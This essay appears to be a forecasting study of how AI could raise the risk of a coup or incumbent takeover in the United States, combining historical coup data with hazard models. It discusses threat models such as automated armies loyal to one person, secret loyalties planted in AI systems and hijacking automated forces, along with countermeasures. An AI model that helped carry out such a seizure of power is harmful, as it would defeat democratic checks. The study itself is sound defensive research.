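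Rulers have tried to exploit the same dependence by dividing their armed forces, so that a plotter in one force may face resistance from another. In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) studied this practice, called *counterbalancing*, using data on security forces across countries and over time and case studies of sixteen coup attempts. Counterbalancing made coup attempts less likely to succeed, more by giving some soldiers an incentive to resist than by making it harder for plotters to coordinate. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of De Bruin's later book, twelve of the sixteen attempts failed, and adding a new rival force was associated with more attempts, perhaps because it angers the regular army.

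Gassebner and colleagues found that no measure of *coup-proofing*, the general name for such precautions, was a robust predictor of coups. Their study counts both failed and successful attempts, whereas De Bruin found an effect on whether attempts succeed. According to Hamilton College's summary of De Bruin's article, counterbalancing is not associated with fewer attempts. A member of Gassebner's team calls the two sets of findings consistent in a book note for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO).

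If coups fail because soldiers are willing to resist, an army of machines that all obey one person would lose that protection. An army with machines from several suppliers, under different commanders, might keep it. De Bruin's result also suggests that changing the help available to plotters can affect mₛ without affecting mₐ, in which case the low ceilings would still apply.

The best numbers on what happens when security forces stop obeying come from research on mass protest. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth 2008) covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to change a government, end an occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, large-scale defections by the security forces multiplied the odds of success by 4.44. Such defections occurred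 in about 52 percent of successful nonviolent campaigns, so nearly half of those successes happened without them.

We can combine these figures to estimate what would happen if soldiers could no longer defect. If defections multiply the odds of success by 4.44 and accompany 52 percent of successes, nonviolent campaigns without any defections would succeed about 40 percent of the time. The target's chance of surviving would rise from 47 to 60 percent, a factor of only 1.3. E-International Relations' *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a review of Chenoweth and Stephan's later book, reports that defections raise the probability of success by 60 percent. If that means a factor of 1.6, the success rate without defections would be similar, at about 43 percent.

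The effect could be smaller, because soldiers may abandon a government after it has begun to lose. It could also be larger. Stephan and Chenoweth did not count defections by civil servants, and they note that many of the 1989 revolutions in Europe succeeded without the security forces changing sides. AI that also made strikes and resignations harmless would remove more of the protesters' leverage. But even if no campaign succeeded, the target's chance of survival would only rise from 47 to 100 percent, a factor of 2.1. The calculation also leaves out rulers whose fear of provoking such a campaign now reduces the number of attempts.

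### What a 10 percent forecast implies

A forecaster who already has a probability in mind can work backwards to the multiplier it requires. For a probability P over five years, the annual hazard is −ln(1 − P)/5, so a 10% probability requires a hazard of 0.021 a year.

| Five-year probability | Annual hazard | Multiple of Polity (0.0004) | Multiple of V-Dem (0.0007) | Multiple of corrected hazard (0.0025) | Multiple of Freedom House (0.006) |
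|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0020 | 5 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 5% | 0.010 | 26 | 15 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 0.021 | 53 | 30 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| 20% | 0.045 | 112 | 64 | 18 | 7.4 |

Someone who starts from the Polity hazard and forecasts a 10 percent chance of democratic collapse is claiming that AI would raise American risk almost halfway to that of Germany in 1932, which Treisman estimated at 115 times the American level. In the earlier run that Good Authority published, the American hazard was below 1 in 3,000 and Germany's multiple was 78. On those figures, the same forecast is at least 63 times the American hazard, or at least four-fifths of Germany's multiple. The forecast sounds less extreme next to the record of the average democracy, which has had about an 11 percent chance of collapsing in any five years. By that comparison, it implies that AI would remove nearly all the extra protection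 the United States has had.

The forecast hazard of 0.021 a year could mean one attempt every 47 years if every attempt succeeds, or one every 24 years if half succeed. The second rate is about 3.3 times the rate implied by the single American attempt since 1945, and close to the worldwide rate of coup attempts.

The evidence from protest suggests that a success rate near half is not far-fetched. If removing humans' power to refuse helped a usurper as much as defections have helped protesters, it would multiply the usurper's odds of success by 4.44. The chance of success would then rise from the 20 percent implied by the corrected hazard to 52 percent, so mₛ would be 2.6. With no change in the number of attempts, the five-year probability would be 3.2 percent. It would be a little over 9 percent if attempts also tripled, and 28 percent if they rose tenfold. Disagreement about m should therefore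 be mostly about how many more people would try.

Some of those people would be new kinds of perpetrator, whom a multiplier handles badly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists three possible sources of a military power grab: a country's enemies, people at the companies that build its military systems, and those already in office. It notes that a cyber-attack on automated forces could hand them over to the attacker instead of merely disabling them. Foreign enemies and company staff have no usable historical rate, so their hazard has to be added:

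h_AI = m · h₀ + h_new

Suppose these new perpetrators add 0.005 to the annual hazard. That addition alone would multiply the Polity hazard by 13.5, but the Freedom House hazard by only 1.8. Forecasters should therefore never apply a multiplier judged plausible for one baseline to another.

### The case for a large multiplier

If human refusal is the main reason an American president or general cannot seize power, then removing it changes both parts of the multiplier, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the number of people who might try. The chance of success starts low, so it has plenty of room to rise. People who never considered a takeover because it was hopeless would have a reason to consider one. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a leader might first seek a more moderate amount of power and only later turn to a coup, so counting the people who now want to be dictators could underestimate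 how many would attempt one.

The takeover may not require a fully automated army either. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. If soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, as Singh argues, a small automated force that looked unbeatable could lead a much larger human army to stand aside.

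Armed forces also have reasons to give up the protection voluntarily. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will conclude that AI should replace human operators because it is faster, possibly cheaper and free of human limitations. It also asks whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons could be allowed to disobey as a human might. Designers may well decide that a weapon that can refuse orders is too unreliable to deploy. If so, an automated army would have no equivalent of an officer who refuses orders, even if nobody who bought the weapons was planning a coup.

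Together, these arguments could justify a tenfold or larger increase in attempts, but they depend on conditions that Davidson and colleagues state. The AI must be far more capable than the systems of early 2025, and for singular or secret loyalties to matter, governments and armies must have put it into key positions. A large m describes a country where that has already happened, so a forecaster should not apply it to years when people still do most of the work.

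### The case for a small multiplier

State officials and judges, who do not work for the president, helped block the attempt to overturn the 2020 election. A president who replaced federal employees with loyal AI would still have to deal with them. Force might eventually overcome their resistance, but a president who wants to appear to act legally, as most leaders who extend their terms do, must win their cooperation or defeat them in court. AI in the army and federal agencies would not directly achieve either.

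Partial automation may also achieve much less than it seems to. In the example of the twelve-person plot with r at 0.7, AI that replaces all eleven recruits makes an attempt 51 times as likely to get under way, while AI that replaces only six makes it 8.5 times as likely. The other five can still refuse or talk, and the plotter has to approach them knowing that one leak could end the plot. This conflicts with the argument about a few battalions, and which is right depends on whether the automated part of the army can defeat or intimidate the human part.

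Defenders would have AI as well. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that AI might strengthen institutions by improving record-keeping and coordination and by reducing corruption. That depends on whether AI mainly helps human overseers or replaces them. An inspector general with an AI auditor could notice unusual orders or purchases much sooner than one who relies on staff alone. If such uses halved the advantage in the earlier calculation, the odds of success would be multiplied by 2.2 instead of 4.44. The chance of success would rise from 20 to 35 percent, and with no more attempts than before, the five-year probability would be 2.2 percent.

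Davidson and colleagues think countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels if work on them begins early. They recommend, among other measures, that governments buy military AI from several independent providers, that no single person control enough of it to stage a coup, and that AI developers share their strongest systems with several independent parties. The first two measures would recreate counterbalancing with machines, which De Bruin's evidence suggests should make coup attempts less likely to succeed. They might do little to discourage attempts, and the protection would disappear if one person had already planted the same secret loyalty in every provider's systems.

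A small multiplier is therefore most plausible while automation is partial and oversight bodies have AI about as good as the executive's. Under those conditions, multipliers between 1 and 3 fit the evidence better than multipliers above 10. Applying that lower range to the corrected American hazard gives a risk of 1.2 to 3.7 percent over five years. The estimate should move towards the larger multipliers if one person gains command of most of an automated force, or if only one side can use the strongest systems.

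## Would the same change make some kinds of overthrow rarer?

An automated army that helped a president defy the courts would also protect that president from the generals, because plotters could not turn the army against the president if its machines obeyed only the commander-in-chief. A single multiplier for "coups" would therefore mix a risk that AI raises with one that it may lower. A forecaster can avoid this by using a separate hazard and multiplier for each route to power.

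### Adding up separate routes

Statisticians call such routes *competing risks*, because whichever event comes first prevents the others. The total annual hazard is the sum of the separate ones:

h = h_coup + h_incumbent + h_other

If the hazards stay constant for T years, the probability that democracy ends by route k is

P_k = (h_k / h) · (1 − e^(−hT))

The second bracket is the chance that democracy ends at all, and h_k / h is the share of that chance that comes from the route.

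Suppose coups and incumbent takeovers each have a hazard of 1 percent a year. Over ten years, each has a 9.1 percent chance of ending the democracy. If the takeover hazard rises to 10 percent a year and the coup hazard stays at 1 percent, the chance that a coup ends the democracy falls to 6.1 percent, because the incumbent is more likely to end it first.

### How democracies have ended

Treisman classified 195 cases in which a country fell below the Polity or Freedom House threshold and compared them with the Lexical Index's classification.

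| Dataset | Period | Coup | Incumbent takeover | Invasion or civil war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polity | Since the early 1800s | 44% | 49% | 8% |
| Lexical Index | Since the early 1800s | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| Freedom House | Since 1972 | 23% | 76% | 1% |

The Freedom House split looks different partly because it covers only recent decades. In all three datasets, coups against democracies have declined and are now rarer than incumbent takeovers. Treisman attributes the growing share of takeovers to the sharp fall in coups, since the rate of takeovers is not historically unusual. The growing share is therefore poor evidence that presidents have become more dangerous.

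The fall in coups may not last. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) records how more than 1,900 regimes of all kinds ended between 1789 and 2016. Coups came in waves, with peaks in the 1840s and 1850s, the 1930s, and the 1960s and 1970s. A forecast based on the low rate around 1900 would have badly underestimated the two later peaks.

In Treisman's separate models of coups and incumbent takeovers, fitted to the Polity data, doubling a country's income cuts the coup hazard by about 43 percent and the takeover hazard by about 33 percent. Having more democratic neighbours lowers the coup hazard but has almost no estimated effect on takeovers. After the Cold War, the estimated coup hazard falls to about a quarter of its earlier level, while the estimated takeover hazard rises by about 60 percent. Neither change is statistically significant,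 but *Leadership Transitions and Survival* has firmer evidence on takeovers. In its data, the odds that a leader would attempt an autocoup were 55 percent lower during the Cold War than afterwards.

The American risk is probably weighted towards incumbent takeover. The thesis counts 27 autocoup attempts in 1,642 country-years of presidential democracy, or 1.6 percent a year, but only one in 2,368 country-years of parliamentary democracy. The presidential rate is close to the 1.3 percent a year implied by the single American attempt since 1945. Treisman did not find that presidential systems were significantly more likely to break down through incumbent takeover, so they may produce more attempts without many more successes.

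### Two multipliers instead of one

For the reference case, we can split the corrected hazard of 0.0025 a year into 0.0006 for coups and 0.0019 for incumbent takeovers, roughly the same proportions as in Freedom House's cases. The multipliers of 5 and one-fifth in the table are only illustrations.

| Assumption | Coup hazard | Takeover hazard | Five-year probability | Coups' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
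| AI has no effect | 0.0006 | 0.0019 | 1.2% | 24% |
| Machines obey the president: takeovers × 5, coups ÷ 5 | 0.00012 | 0.0095 | 4.7% | 1% |
| Machines obey a few officers: coups × 5 | 0.003 | 0.0019 | 2.4% | 61% |
| One multiplier of 5 for both | 0.003 | 0.0095 | 6.1% | 24% |

The single multiplier gives the highest figure because it assumes that the machines would help both the president against the constitution and the officers against the president. Both could happen in different years or different branches of the armed forces, but one army cannot be fully loyal to both sides. The estimate also depends on the split between kinds of overthrow. Using Polity's shares lowers the figure for the case in which machines obey the president from 4.7 percent to 3.2 percent.

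In a country where coups are the main danger, the fall in coups and the rise in autocoups nearly cancel out. Successful coups have occurred at about 0.02 per country-year worldwide, and the 64 successful autocoups in the thesis come to about 0.005. If AI divided the coup rate by five and multiplied the autocoup rate by five, the total would rise only from 0.025 to 0.029. The total alone would understate AI's effect, because autocoups would go from 20 percent of successful seizures to 86 percent.

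These calculations treat the two multipliers as separate choices, but they are probably linked. In *The Rush To Personalize*, Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin start from the view that a dictator's allies limit the dictator's power by threatening a coup. In Libya, Muammar Gaddafi at first shared power with a council of twelve officers. After some of them joined a failed coup in 1975, he cut the council to five members, and it was abolished in 1977. In the wider data, failed assassinations and the outbreak of civil war did not lead to the same rapid concentration of power, which suggests that it depends on defeating a threat from inside the regime.

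If machines made coups hopeless, the threat of a coup would no longer restrain rulers, even if no coup took place. If this argument holds, anyone who assumes a large fall in the coup hazard should also assume some rise in the takeover hazard. The link is probably weaker in the United States, where courts and elections, not the threat of a coup, restrain the president. It would matter more after a takeover, when a ruler's own allies might be the only people who could remove the ruler.

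Some breakdowns involve both an incumbent takeover and a military overthrow. In Panama in 1951, the president dissolved parliament and set aside the constitution, and the military then overthrew him. Treisman counts this as an incumbent takeover because the president acted first. If the army had been automated and loyal to the president, the case would still count as an incumbent takeover, but he might have stayed in power.

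### How long do the new rulers last?

If rulers who extend their own terms last longer than those installed by coups, a shift towards incumbent takeovers would be worrying even if the total number of seizures stayed the same. In an early draft of the thesis, rulers who extended their terms had an average tenure of about 11 years, compared with 5 for those installed by coups. In the final version, the difference was smaller, at 9.4 years compared with 6.6.

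Even the smaller gap seems to come mostly from the kinds of countries involved. After accounting for regime type, the economy and political violence, the thesis estimates that rulers installed by coups faced 1.26 times the risk of removal that ordinary leaders did, and autocoup leaders 1.22 times. Neither figure differs significantly from 1. Leaders of military regimes, by contrast, faced about three times the risk of leaders in dominant-party regimes.

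There is better evidence that coups and autocoups damage institutions differently. Polity scores fell sharply after coups but typically recovered within two years, whereas after autocoups they stayed down. Two years is too short to show entrenchment, and many of the countries that had coups already had low scores.

A dictatorship can also continue after its ruler falls. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) distinguish between the survival of a leader, of a *regime* (the rules that determine which group leaders can come from) and of an unbroken spell of autocracy. In Iran, clerical rule replaced the monarchy in 1979 with no democracy in between, so one spell of autocracy included two regimes. The clerical regime then continued after its first leader died.

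Only about 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than one leadership change in four led to democracy.

These data give three exit rates. Leaders lasted about seven years before being ousted, so roughly 14 percent were ousted each year. The 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 covered 4,587 country-years, which would make the failure rate 6.1 percent a year if every one had fallen. Some were still in power in 2010, so 5 percent is a reasonable estimate. Since fewer than half of failures led to democracy, countries probably left autocracy at a rate of about 2.5 percent a year. That rate may be higher now, because regime failures have led to democracy more often since the Cold War.

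About 13 percent of military regimes failed each year, compared with about 2 percent of monarchies. *Personalist dictatorships*, where one person controls policy and appointments, usually fell with their leader. They are the closest historical parallel to one person ruling through AI, but the parallel is weak if the AI would go on to obey the ruler's chosen heir.

Preventing coups alone would not entrench a ruler. Coups account for about a third of leaders' exits from power in autocracies, according to research cited in the thesis. If AI eliminated coups but left the rate of other exits unchanged, the average tenure would lengthen by only half. To lengthen it tenfold, AI would also have to protect rulers from uprisings, election defeats and rivals in their own party, and solve the problem of succession.

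### Seizing power and keeping it

A *two-state model* shows how entry into autocracy and exit from it combine. Suppose a democracy becomes autocratic at a rate of a per year, and an autocracy becomes democratic at a rate of b. For a country that starts as a democracy, the chance of being autocratic after t years is

A(t) = a / (a + b) · (1 − e^(−(a + b)t))

The table uses an entry rate of 0.5 percent a year, twice the corrected American hazard.

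| Exit rate per year | After 5 years | After 20 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (a round starting figure) | 2.2% | 6.6% | 11% |
| 2.5% (estimated from the historical data) | 2.3% | 7.5% | 16% |
| 0.4% (a tenth of the round figure) | 2.4% | 9.2% | 33% |
| 0.25% (a tenth of the historical estimate) | 2.5% | 9.3% | 35% |
| 0% (no exit) | 2.5% | 9.5% | 39% |

Over five years, the exit rate hardly matters, because few countries that become autocratic have had time to become democratic again. Cutting it from 4 percent to 0.4 percent a year raises the probability that a country is autocratic at the end of that period from 2.2 to 2.4 percent. After a century, the same cut triples the probability, from 11 to 33 percent. It also lengthens the average autocratic spell from 25 years to 250.

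The model assumes a constant risk of seizure throughout the century. If the risk were confined to a short window, the exit rate would matter even more in the long run, because no later seizures would replace the autocracies that ended. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a seizure during the window and none afterwards. At the historical exit rate of 2.5 percent, the chance that a seizure occurs and the resulting autocracy still exists a century later is 0.8 percent. At a tenth of that exit rate, it is 7.8 percent.

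The probability of a seizure within the window and the probability of lasting entrenchment therefore need separate estimates. A forecaster could reasonably think a seizure unlikely and still attribute most of the expected harm to the small chance that it lasts. Another might think an AI-enabled takeover fairly likely but no more durable than past dictatorships.

The exit rate also depends on which outcome the forecaster fears. The historical estimate for a return to democracy is 2.5 percent a year. The rate is about 5 percent if the forecaster fears one group keeping power indefinitely, because replacement by a rival dictatorship then also counts as an exit.

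Only arguments about AI can support very low exit rates, because no type of regime in the data had a rate nearly that low. Even monarchies failed at eight times the 0.25 percent rate used in the table, and those that survived the decades after the Second World War were unusually durable.

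## What if AI changes the process that produced the historical rates?

The estimates so far take a historical hazard and scale it, split it by route or add something to it. Scaling assumes that poverty, recession, a short democratic history and the other causes of past breakdowns will have the same influence as before. Treisman likewise says his forecasts hold only if current trends and mechanisms persist. AI might cause a *structural break*, a lasting change in the process that generates the events, after which estimates based on older data would be misleading.

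A break can change the weights on income, growth and democratic experience in Treisman's survival model, which a multiplier leaves fixed. If AI removed the protection that wealth gives, the weight on income would fall to zero. On the Polity estimates, the hazard would then rise nearly eight times as much for a country with $55,000 per head as for one with $2,000, because the poorer country had little protection to lose.

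### What changed after the Cold War

The best-documented break in the record of coups came around the end of the Cold War. Goemans and Marinov (2011), in *Electoral Reversals*, found 233 successful coups between 1960 and 2004 by checking how leaders in 164 countries took and left office. Some years between 1960 and 1980 had ten or more, and every year before 1991 had at least one. After the Cold War, some years had none. An earlier draft, *Putsch for Democracy* (Goemans and Marinov, 2008), counted 42 countries in 1976 whose leaders had come to power through a coup, and 21 in 2004.

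What coup leaders did with power changed even more. Of 167 coups from 1960 to 1990, only 25 percent led to a competitive election within five years, compared with 74 percent of 43 coups from 1991 to 2004. (If a country had several coups in one year, only the last is counted.) In both periods, the coup leader was out of power after more than three-quarters of these elections.

Goemans and Marinov attribute the change to foreign aid. When the Soviet Union dissolved, poor countries lost their main alternative to Western aid, and Western donors began to withhold money from coup leaders who did not hold elections (Goemans 2014, *A coup for democracy*). After 1991, Western aid fell by about 20 percent following a coup, whereas earlier coups had made no difference to it on average.

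Their model shows how this could prevent coups without making them harder to carry out. A plotter who does nothing gets a payoff t_sq. An attempt succeeds with probability α, and failure pays nothing. After a success, the plotter can try to keep power, which works with probability β and pays 1, or hold an election and accept the policy that the median voter wants, worth t_m. An attempt is worthwhile if

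α · max(β, t_m) > t_sq

For example, suppose α is 0.5, t_sq is 0.3, t_m is 0.4 and β is 0.8. After a coup, trying to keep power is better than holding an election. The coup attempt is therefore worth 0.4, which is more than t_sq, so the plotter acts. If the threat of losing aid cuts β to 0.3, holding an election becomes the better choice after a coup, but the attempt is now worth only 0.2. The plotter no longer attempts a coup, although α has not changed. Plotters may still act if their preferences are closer to the median voter's than the current ruler's preferences are, so the coups that remain are of a different kind.

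This mechanism has some support in the data. From 1991 to 2001, moving from low to high dependence on aid raised the annual chance of a post-coup election from 12 to 30 percent. Before 1991, aid dependence had no detectable effect. It is less clear how much of the fall in coups came from aid. The 2008 draft rules out economic development as the cause, because average income outside the West was about the same in 1995 as in 1975. The 2011 draft lists rising affluence and more professional armies among the likely causes, and notes that coups were already declining in the 1980s, when American policy had begun to shift. The published version, Marinov and Goemans's *Coups and Democracy* (2014), claims only that the theory helps explain the decline.

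A country can also hold an election without becoming a democracy, and political scientists still dispute how much coups now help countries democratize. Among successful coups against dictatorships, 14 percent led to democracy within two years from 1950 to 1989, and 40 percent did from 1990 to 2015. But half of the later coups installed a new dictatorship, only slightly fewer than the earlier 56 percent. Predictive Heuristics' *Good coup, bad coup* (2015) looked at 227 successful coups from all periods and found that the most common outcome, in 41 percent of cases, was that the country had the same broad category of Polity score two years later as before.

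The evidence on whether the recent coups caused the moves to democracy depends on which years are compared. Models that compare years with and without a recent coup in the same country show a positive link after 1989. Those that make the comparison within a single dictatorship show no significant link, but dictatorships so short-lived that every year follows a recent coup contribute nothing to that estimate. Four such cases, in Egypt, Guinea-Bissau, Haiti and Niger, explain much of the disagreement. The benefit to democracy is therefore uncertain, although the rise in elections is well established.

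This break made coups rarer, with successful coups falling from about 5.4 a year worldwide to 3.1. The same proportional drop in a 4 percent annual hazard of a coup attempt would cut the five-year probability from 18 to 11 percent. A forecast about AI should therefore allow for breaks that lower the risk as well as ones that raise it.

The United States does not depend on foreign aid, so the pressure that restrained coup leaders in Niger does not protect it. AI might also weaken that pressure in countries that do depend on aid. Goemans says that coup leaders who don't hold elections would lack the money to pay their troops and keep the economy going. A junta with an automated army would have fewer troops to pay, which could push β back up.

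### A break can hide in the total

Treisman's other datasets, like his Polity estimates, show fewer coups and more incumbent takeovers after the Cold War. The table gives each estimated hazard after 1989 as a multiple of its earlier level.

| Dataset | Coups | Incumbent takeovers | All breakdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polity | 0.28 | 1.63 | 0.51 |
| Freedom House | 0.41 | 1.94 | 1.22 |
| Lexical Index | 0.49 | 2.80 | 0.58 |

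In the Freedom House data, the estimated coup hazard more than halved and the estimated takeover hazard nearly doubled, so a forecaster who looked only at all breakdowns combined would see little change. However, the three datasets cover many of the same events, and none of the nine figures differs significantly from 1. The Polity figure for coups is compatible with anything from a 93 percent fall to a 14 percent rise. Even three decades after the largest political shift of the period, there have been too few democratic breakdowns to show how much the hazards changed.

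It is also unclear whether the weights changed. In Goemans and Marinov's 2011 draft, being an electoral democracy made almost no difference to a country's odds of a coup before 1991 but cut them by about 83 percent afterwards. The two estimates differ by almost three standard errors, which is good evidence of a change if the model is right. But a simple count shows a large fall for both dictatorships and democracies. Between 1950 and 1989, 49 percent of dictatorships and 35 percent of democracies had at least one coup, compared with 12 percent of each since 1990. The count does not adjust for income or past coups, and it measures the share of regimes ever affected instead of the risk per year, so the two results need not conflict. Still, it is safer to conclude that coups became rarer in both kinds of regime than that democracies gained special protection.

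### How to test for a break

Three statistical tools can detect shifts like this one. They differ mainly in their assumptions about when the process changes and whether it can change back.

The *Chow test* is for a break at a date chosen in advance. The researcher fits one model to the whole period, then fits separate models before and after the date, and asks whether the separate models fit better by more than chance would explain. For counts of events, the comparison is

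LR = 2 · [n₁ · ln(r₁/r) + n₂ · ln(r₂/r)]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of events before and after the date, r₁ and r₂ are the yearly rates in those periods, and r is the rate over the whole period. Goemans and Marinov's 167 coups in 31 years and 43 in 14 years give rates of 5.4, 3.1 and 4.7 coups a year, so LR is 12.0. If the rate had never changed and coups were independent, a value this high would occur about once in 2,000 tries. Coups cluster in waves, though, so the evidence of a change is weaker than that. But the number of countries grew over the period, so the rate per country fell more steeply than the overall rate.

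A researcher who doesn't know the date of a break can test every plausible date and keep the one that fits best, but this search will also find what looks like a strong break in random data. The standard correction raises the critical value at the 5 percent level from about 3.8 to 8.7. The Cold War break still passes, but by a smaller margin. Bai and Perron extended the approach to several breaks at unknown dates. Their procedure finds the dates that divide the series into the best-fitting segments and adds another break only if it improves the fit enough.

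Under the same correction, the recent surge in African coups is not yet proof of a new break, and luck remains a reasonable explanation. There were about seven successful coups in the 2010s and ten from 2020 through 2025, which gives an LR of 3.2, below even the lower bar.

Statistical tests for a change in the historical rate are of little use during a short transition. They usually exclude the first and last 15 percent of the data as possible dates for the change, because a few years are not enough to estimate a new rate. If AI changed the process in 2027, a test on data starting in 1950 would exclude that date until about 2040, long after a five-year window had closed.

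### When the process can change back

A *regime-switching model* allows the hazard to move repeatedly between a few levels. ("Regime" here means a level of the hazard, not a government.) Hamilton introduced the best-known version to describe how the American economy alternates between growth and recession. Each level has a fixed yearly chance of switching to each of the others. The current level can't be observed directly, so the model estimates it and updates the estimate as events arrive.

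Suppose a country's hazard of breakdown is either 0.0004 or 0.05 a year, and a forecaster gives the higher level a 10 percent chance. A year without a breakdown lowers that chance only to 9.6 percent, while a breakdown raises it to 93 percent. So if AI pushed the United States to the higher level, a quiet first year or two would be very weak evidence of safety, and the danger would not be clear until a breakdown happened. Switching models therefore work best where events are frequent or where many countries share the same level.

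Switching may describe coups better than a single permanent break. The waves of coups that Djuve and her co-authors traced since the French Revolution suggest that dangerous periods come and go. The pressure for elections can also weaken. After the Egyptian military removed an elected president in 2013, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states immediately offered $12 billion in aid. Oxford University Press (2016) cites this case to show that coup leaders with powerful backers can resist demands for democracy much better. A plotter who can count on such a backer faces something like the old, higher β. A forecaster who assumed in 1995 that the fall in coups was permanent could not have allowed for this.

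*Bayesian change-point models* give a probability for each possible date of the break instead of a single best date. They start with prior probabilities for the date and for the hazard before and after it, then update them together using the data. A forecast can therefore reflect the chance that the break came earlier or later than the most likely date, or never happened. Political scientists including Park and Spirling have adapted these models to counts and yes-or-no outcomes, so they suit rare political events better than methods designed for economic growth.

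For the Cold War counts, a simple version compares a constant rate with one that changed in 1991. With a vague prior centred on five coups a year for each period, the data are about 56 times as likely if the rate changed. Someone who initially thought a change as likely as not would then be 98 percent confident that there was one. This calculation also treats coups as independent, so it too overstates the evidence for a change.

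### Has technology ever caused such a break?

Changes in aid policy are only a loose precedent for AI. A closer one would be an earlier technology that changed how people seize power, such as radio, the telephone, the tank or the internet. Communications have clearly affected individual coups. During the 1981 attempt in Spain, the plotters forgot to cut the king's telephone line, and he used it to tell loyal officers to stay away from the plot. Goemans and Marinov use this case to argue that armies learn to avoid such mistakes with practice, which would raise α.

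But one failed coup can't show whether telephones made coups rarer, because a telephone can also help plotters coordinate. The tests for breaks can't settle the question either, because they identify the date of a change but not its cause. Radio and tanks spread gradually, alongside a world depression, a world war and the end of colonial empires, and any of these could explain a shift in the rate. To separate a technology's effect, a researcher would need to compare countries that were more and less exposed to it, as Goemans and Marinov did with aid.

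AI may also differ from these precedents in its relative effects on seizing and keeping power. Goemans and Marinov knew of no argument that any factor would make coups easier while making it harder for the new rulers to stay in power without elections. Automated forces could be such a factor. If a plotter could take over an army by hacking its control systems, the next plotter might do the same, which would produce many takeovers but little entrenchment. If only one person could ever command the machines, both α and β would rise. A single new hazard can't distinguish these outcomes.

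### Adding a possible break to the forecast

A forecaster can still allow for a break that has not happened yet by treating the future as a mixture. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that AI raises the American hazard to 5 percent a year for the whole five-year window, and a 70 percent chance that the hazard stays at the Polity value of 0.0004. The probability of a breakdown is then

P = 0.3 · (1 − e^(−0.25)) + 0.7 · (1 − e^(−0.002)) = 0.0664 + 0.0014 = 6.8 percent

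About 98 percent of this total comes from the possible jump. Replacing 0.0004 with the corrected hazard of 0.0025 raises the total only to 7.5 percent, so the argument over how to code American democracy since 2020 hardly affects the answer. The starting hazard is also so low that even if AI eliminated the risk in every case without a jump, P would fall by only 0.14 percentage points.

The two assumptions about the jump matter far more. The table keeps the hazard at 0.0004 if there is no jump.

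| Chance of a jump | New hazard 1% a year | New hazard 5% a year | New hazard 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| 30% | 1.6% | 6.8% | 19% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 11% | 32% |

For a forecaster who gives a jump a 30 percent chance and considers all three new hazards equally plausible, the estimate is the average of the middle row, 9.2 percent. The calculation also assumes that the jump comes on the first day. If it were equally likely to come at any time during the five years, the central estimate would fall from 6.8 to 3.6 percent.

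Multiplying the Polity hazard by 35 would also give 6.8 percent, but that would mean the country is certain to become moderately more dangerous. Under the mixture, it will probably stay as safe as before but might become very dangerous. A jump with a common cause would probably also affect several countries at once, which separate multipliers for each country would not capture.

### Where do the 30 percent and the 5 percent come from?

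We can estimate from historical data how often hazards have shifted and by how much. If the end of the Cold War is the only clear break in about 75 years of coup records, the method used earlier for rare events, with the same weak prior, gives a 9 percent chance of another in any five years. That break reduced the number of successful coups worldwide by about 43 percent, whereas an increase from 0.0004 to 0.05 would multiply the American hazard by 125. Nothing in the coup record since 1950 supports a 30 percent chance of an increase that large in the next few years.

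None of the three tools can estimate the new hazard either. They estimate each level from the years a country spends at it, and no country has spent a year with an automated army. Both numbers are therefore judgements about AI. A critic could fairly object that the formula makes two guesses look rigorous, and that a forecaster could choose inputs to get the answer they wanted.

But stating the guesses separately lets readers challenge each one. They can compare the 5 percent with known cases. It roughly equals the hazard that Treisman's model gives for Germany in 1932, and is twice the rate at which the average democracy has collapsed since 1999. Someone who uses it is claiming that AI would make American democracy as fragile as the Weimar Republic was in its last full year, and keep it that way for five years. A sceptic can ask what would sustain such a crisis while courts and state governments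 still function.

The 30 percent depends on different, mostly institutional questions: whether the armed forces will automate the units that could decide a coup, whether one person will command them, and whether anyone else will be able to check the units' loyalties. Procurement contracts, military doctrine and independent audits can provide evidence on each question before anyone attempts a takeover.

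Separating the probability of the jump from its size also shows how a forecaster should respond to news. Suppose another forecaster gives the jump only a 10 percent chance but thinks it would raise the hazard to 20 percent a year. The two forecasts are almost the same, at 6.8 and 6.5 percent, so a single overall multiplier would hide the disagreement between them. If the president then gained sole command of a large automated force, and both forecasters agreed that this was the jump they had feared, the first forecast should rise to 22 percent and the second to 63 percent.

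## When would the window open, and how long would it last?

The five-year probabilities so far all start on the day the window opens. The probability of something happening by a fixed date, such as someone using AI to seize power in the United States by the end of 2035, also depends on when the window opens. The five-year length is an assumption, and the real window could be shorter or much longer.

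### When is the window open?

A forecaster needs a test that outsiders could check. One workable test counts the window as open in a country when one person or a small group could direct AI to do the decisive work of seizing power, and nobody outside the group could stop it by refusing to take part. For a president, AI would have to run the military units that could decide a coup, and obey only the president. For the head of an AI company, the company's own systems would have to be able to disable or take over the state's forces, regardless of what the army had bought. These routes could open years apart, so each needs its own date.

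Safeguards close the window if, for example, independent inspectors can confirm that no one person commands enough military AI for a coup. Diffusion closes it if people who are willing and able to resist, and in a position to intervene, get AI about as strong as the plotter's. A Chinese company with equally good AI would not help an American court that a president is ignoring. The window also closes once the distribution of power is settled, either because someone has won or because a lasting arrangement over who commands the AI leaves no opportunity for a coup.

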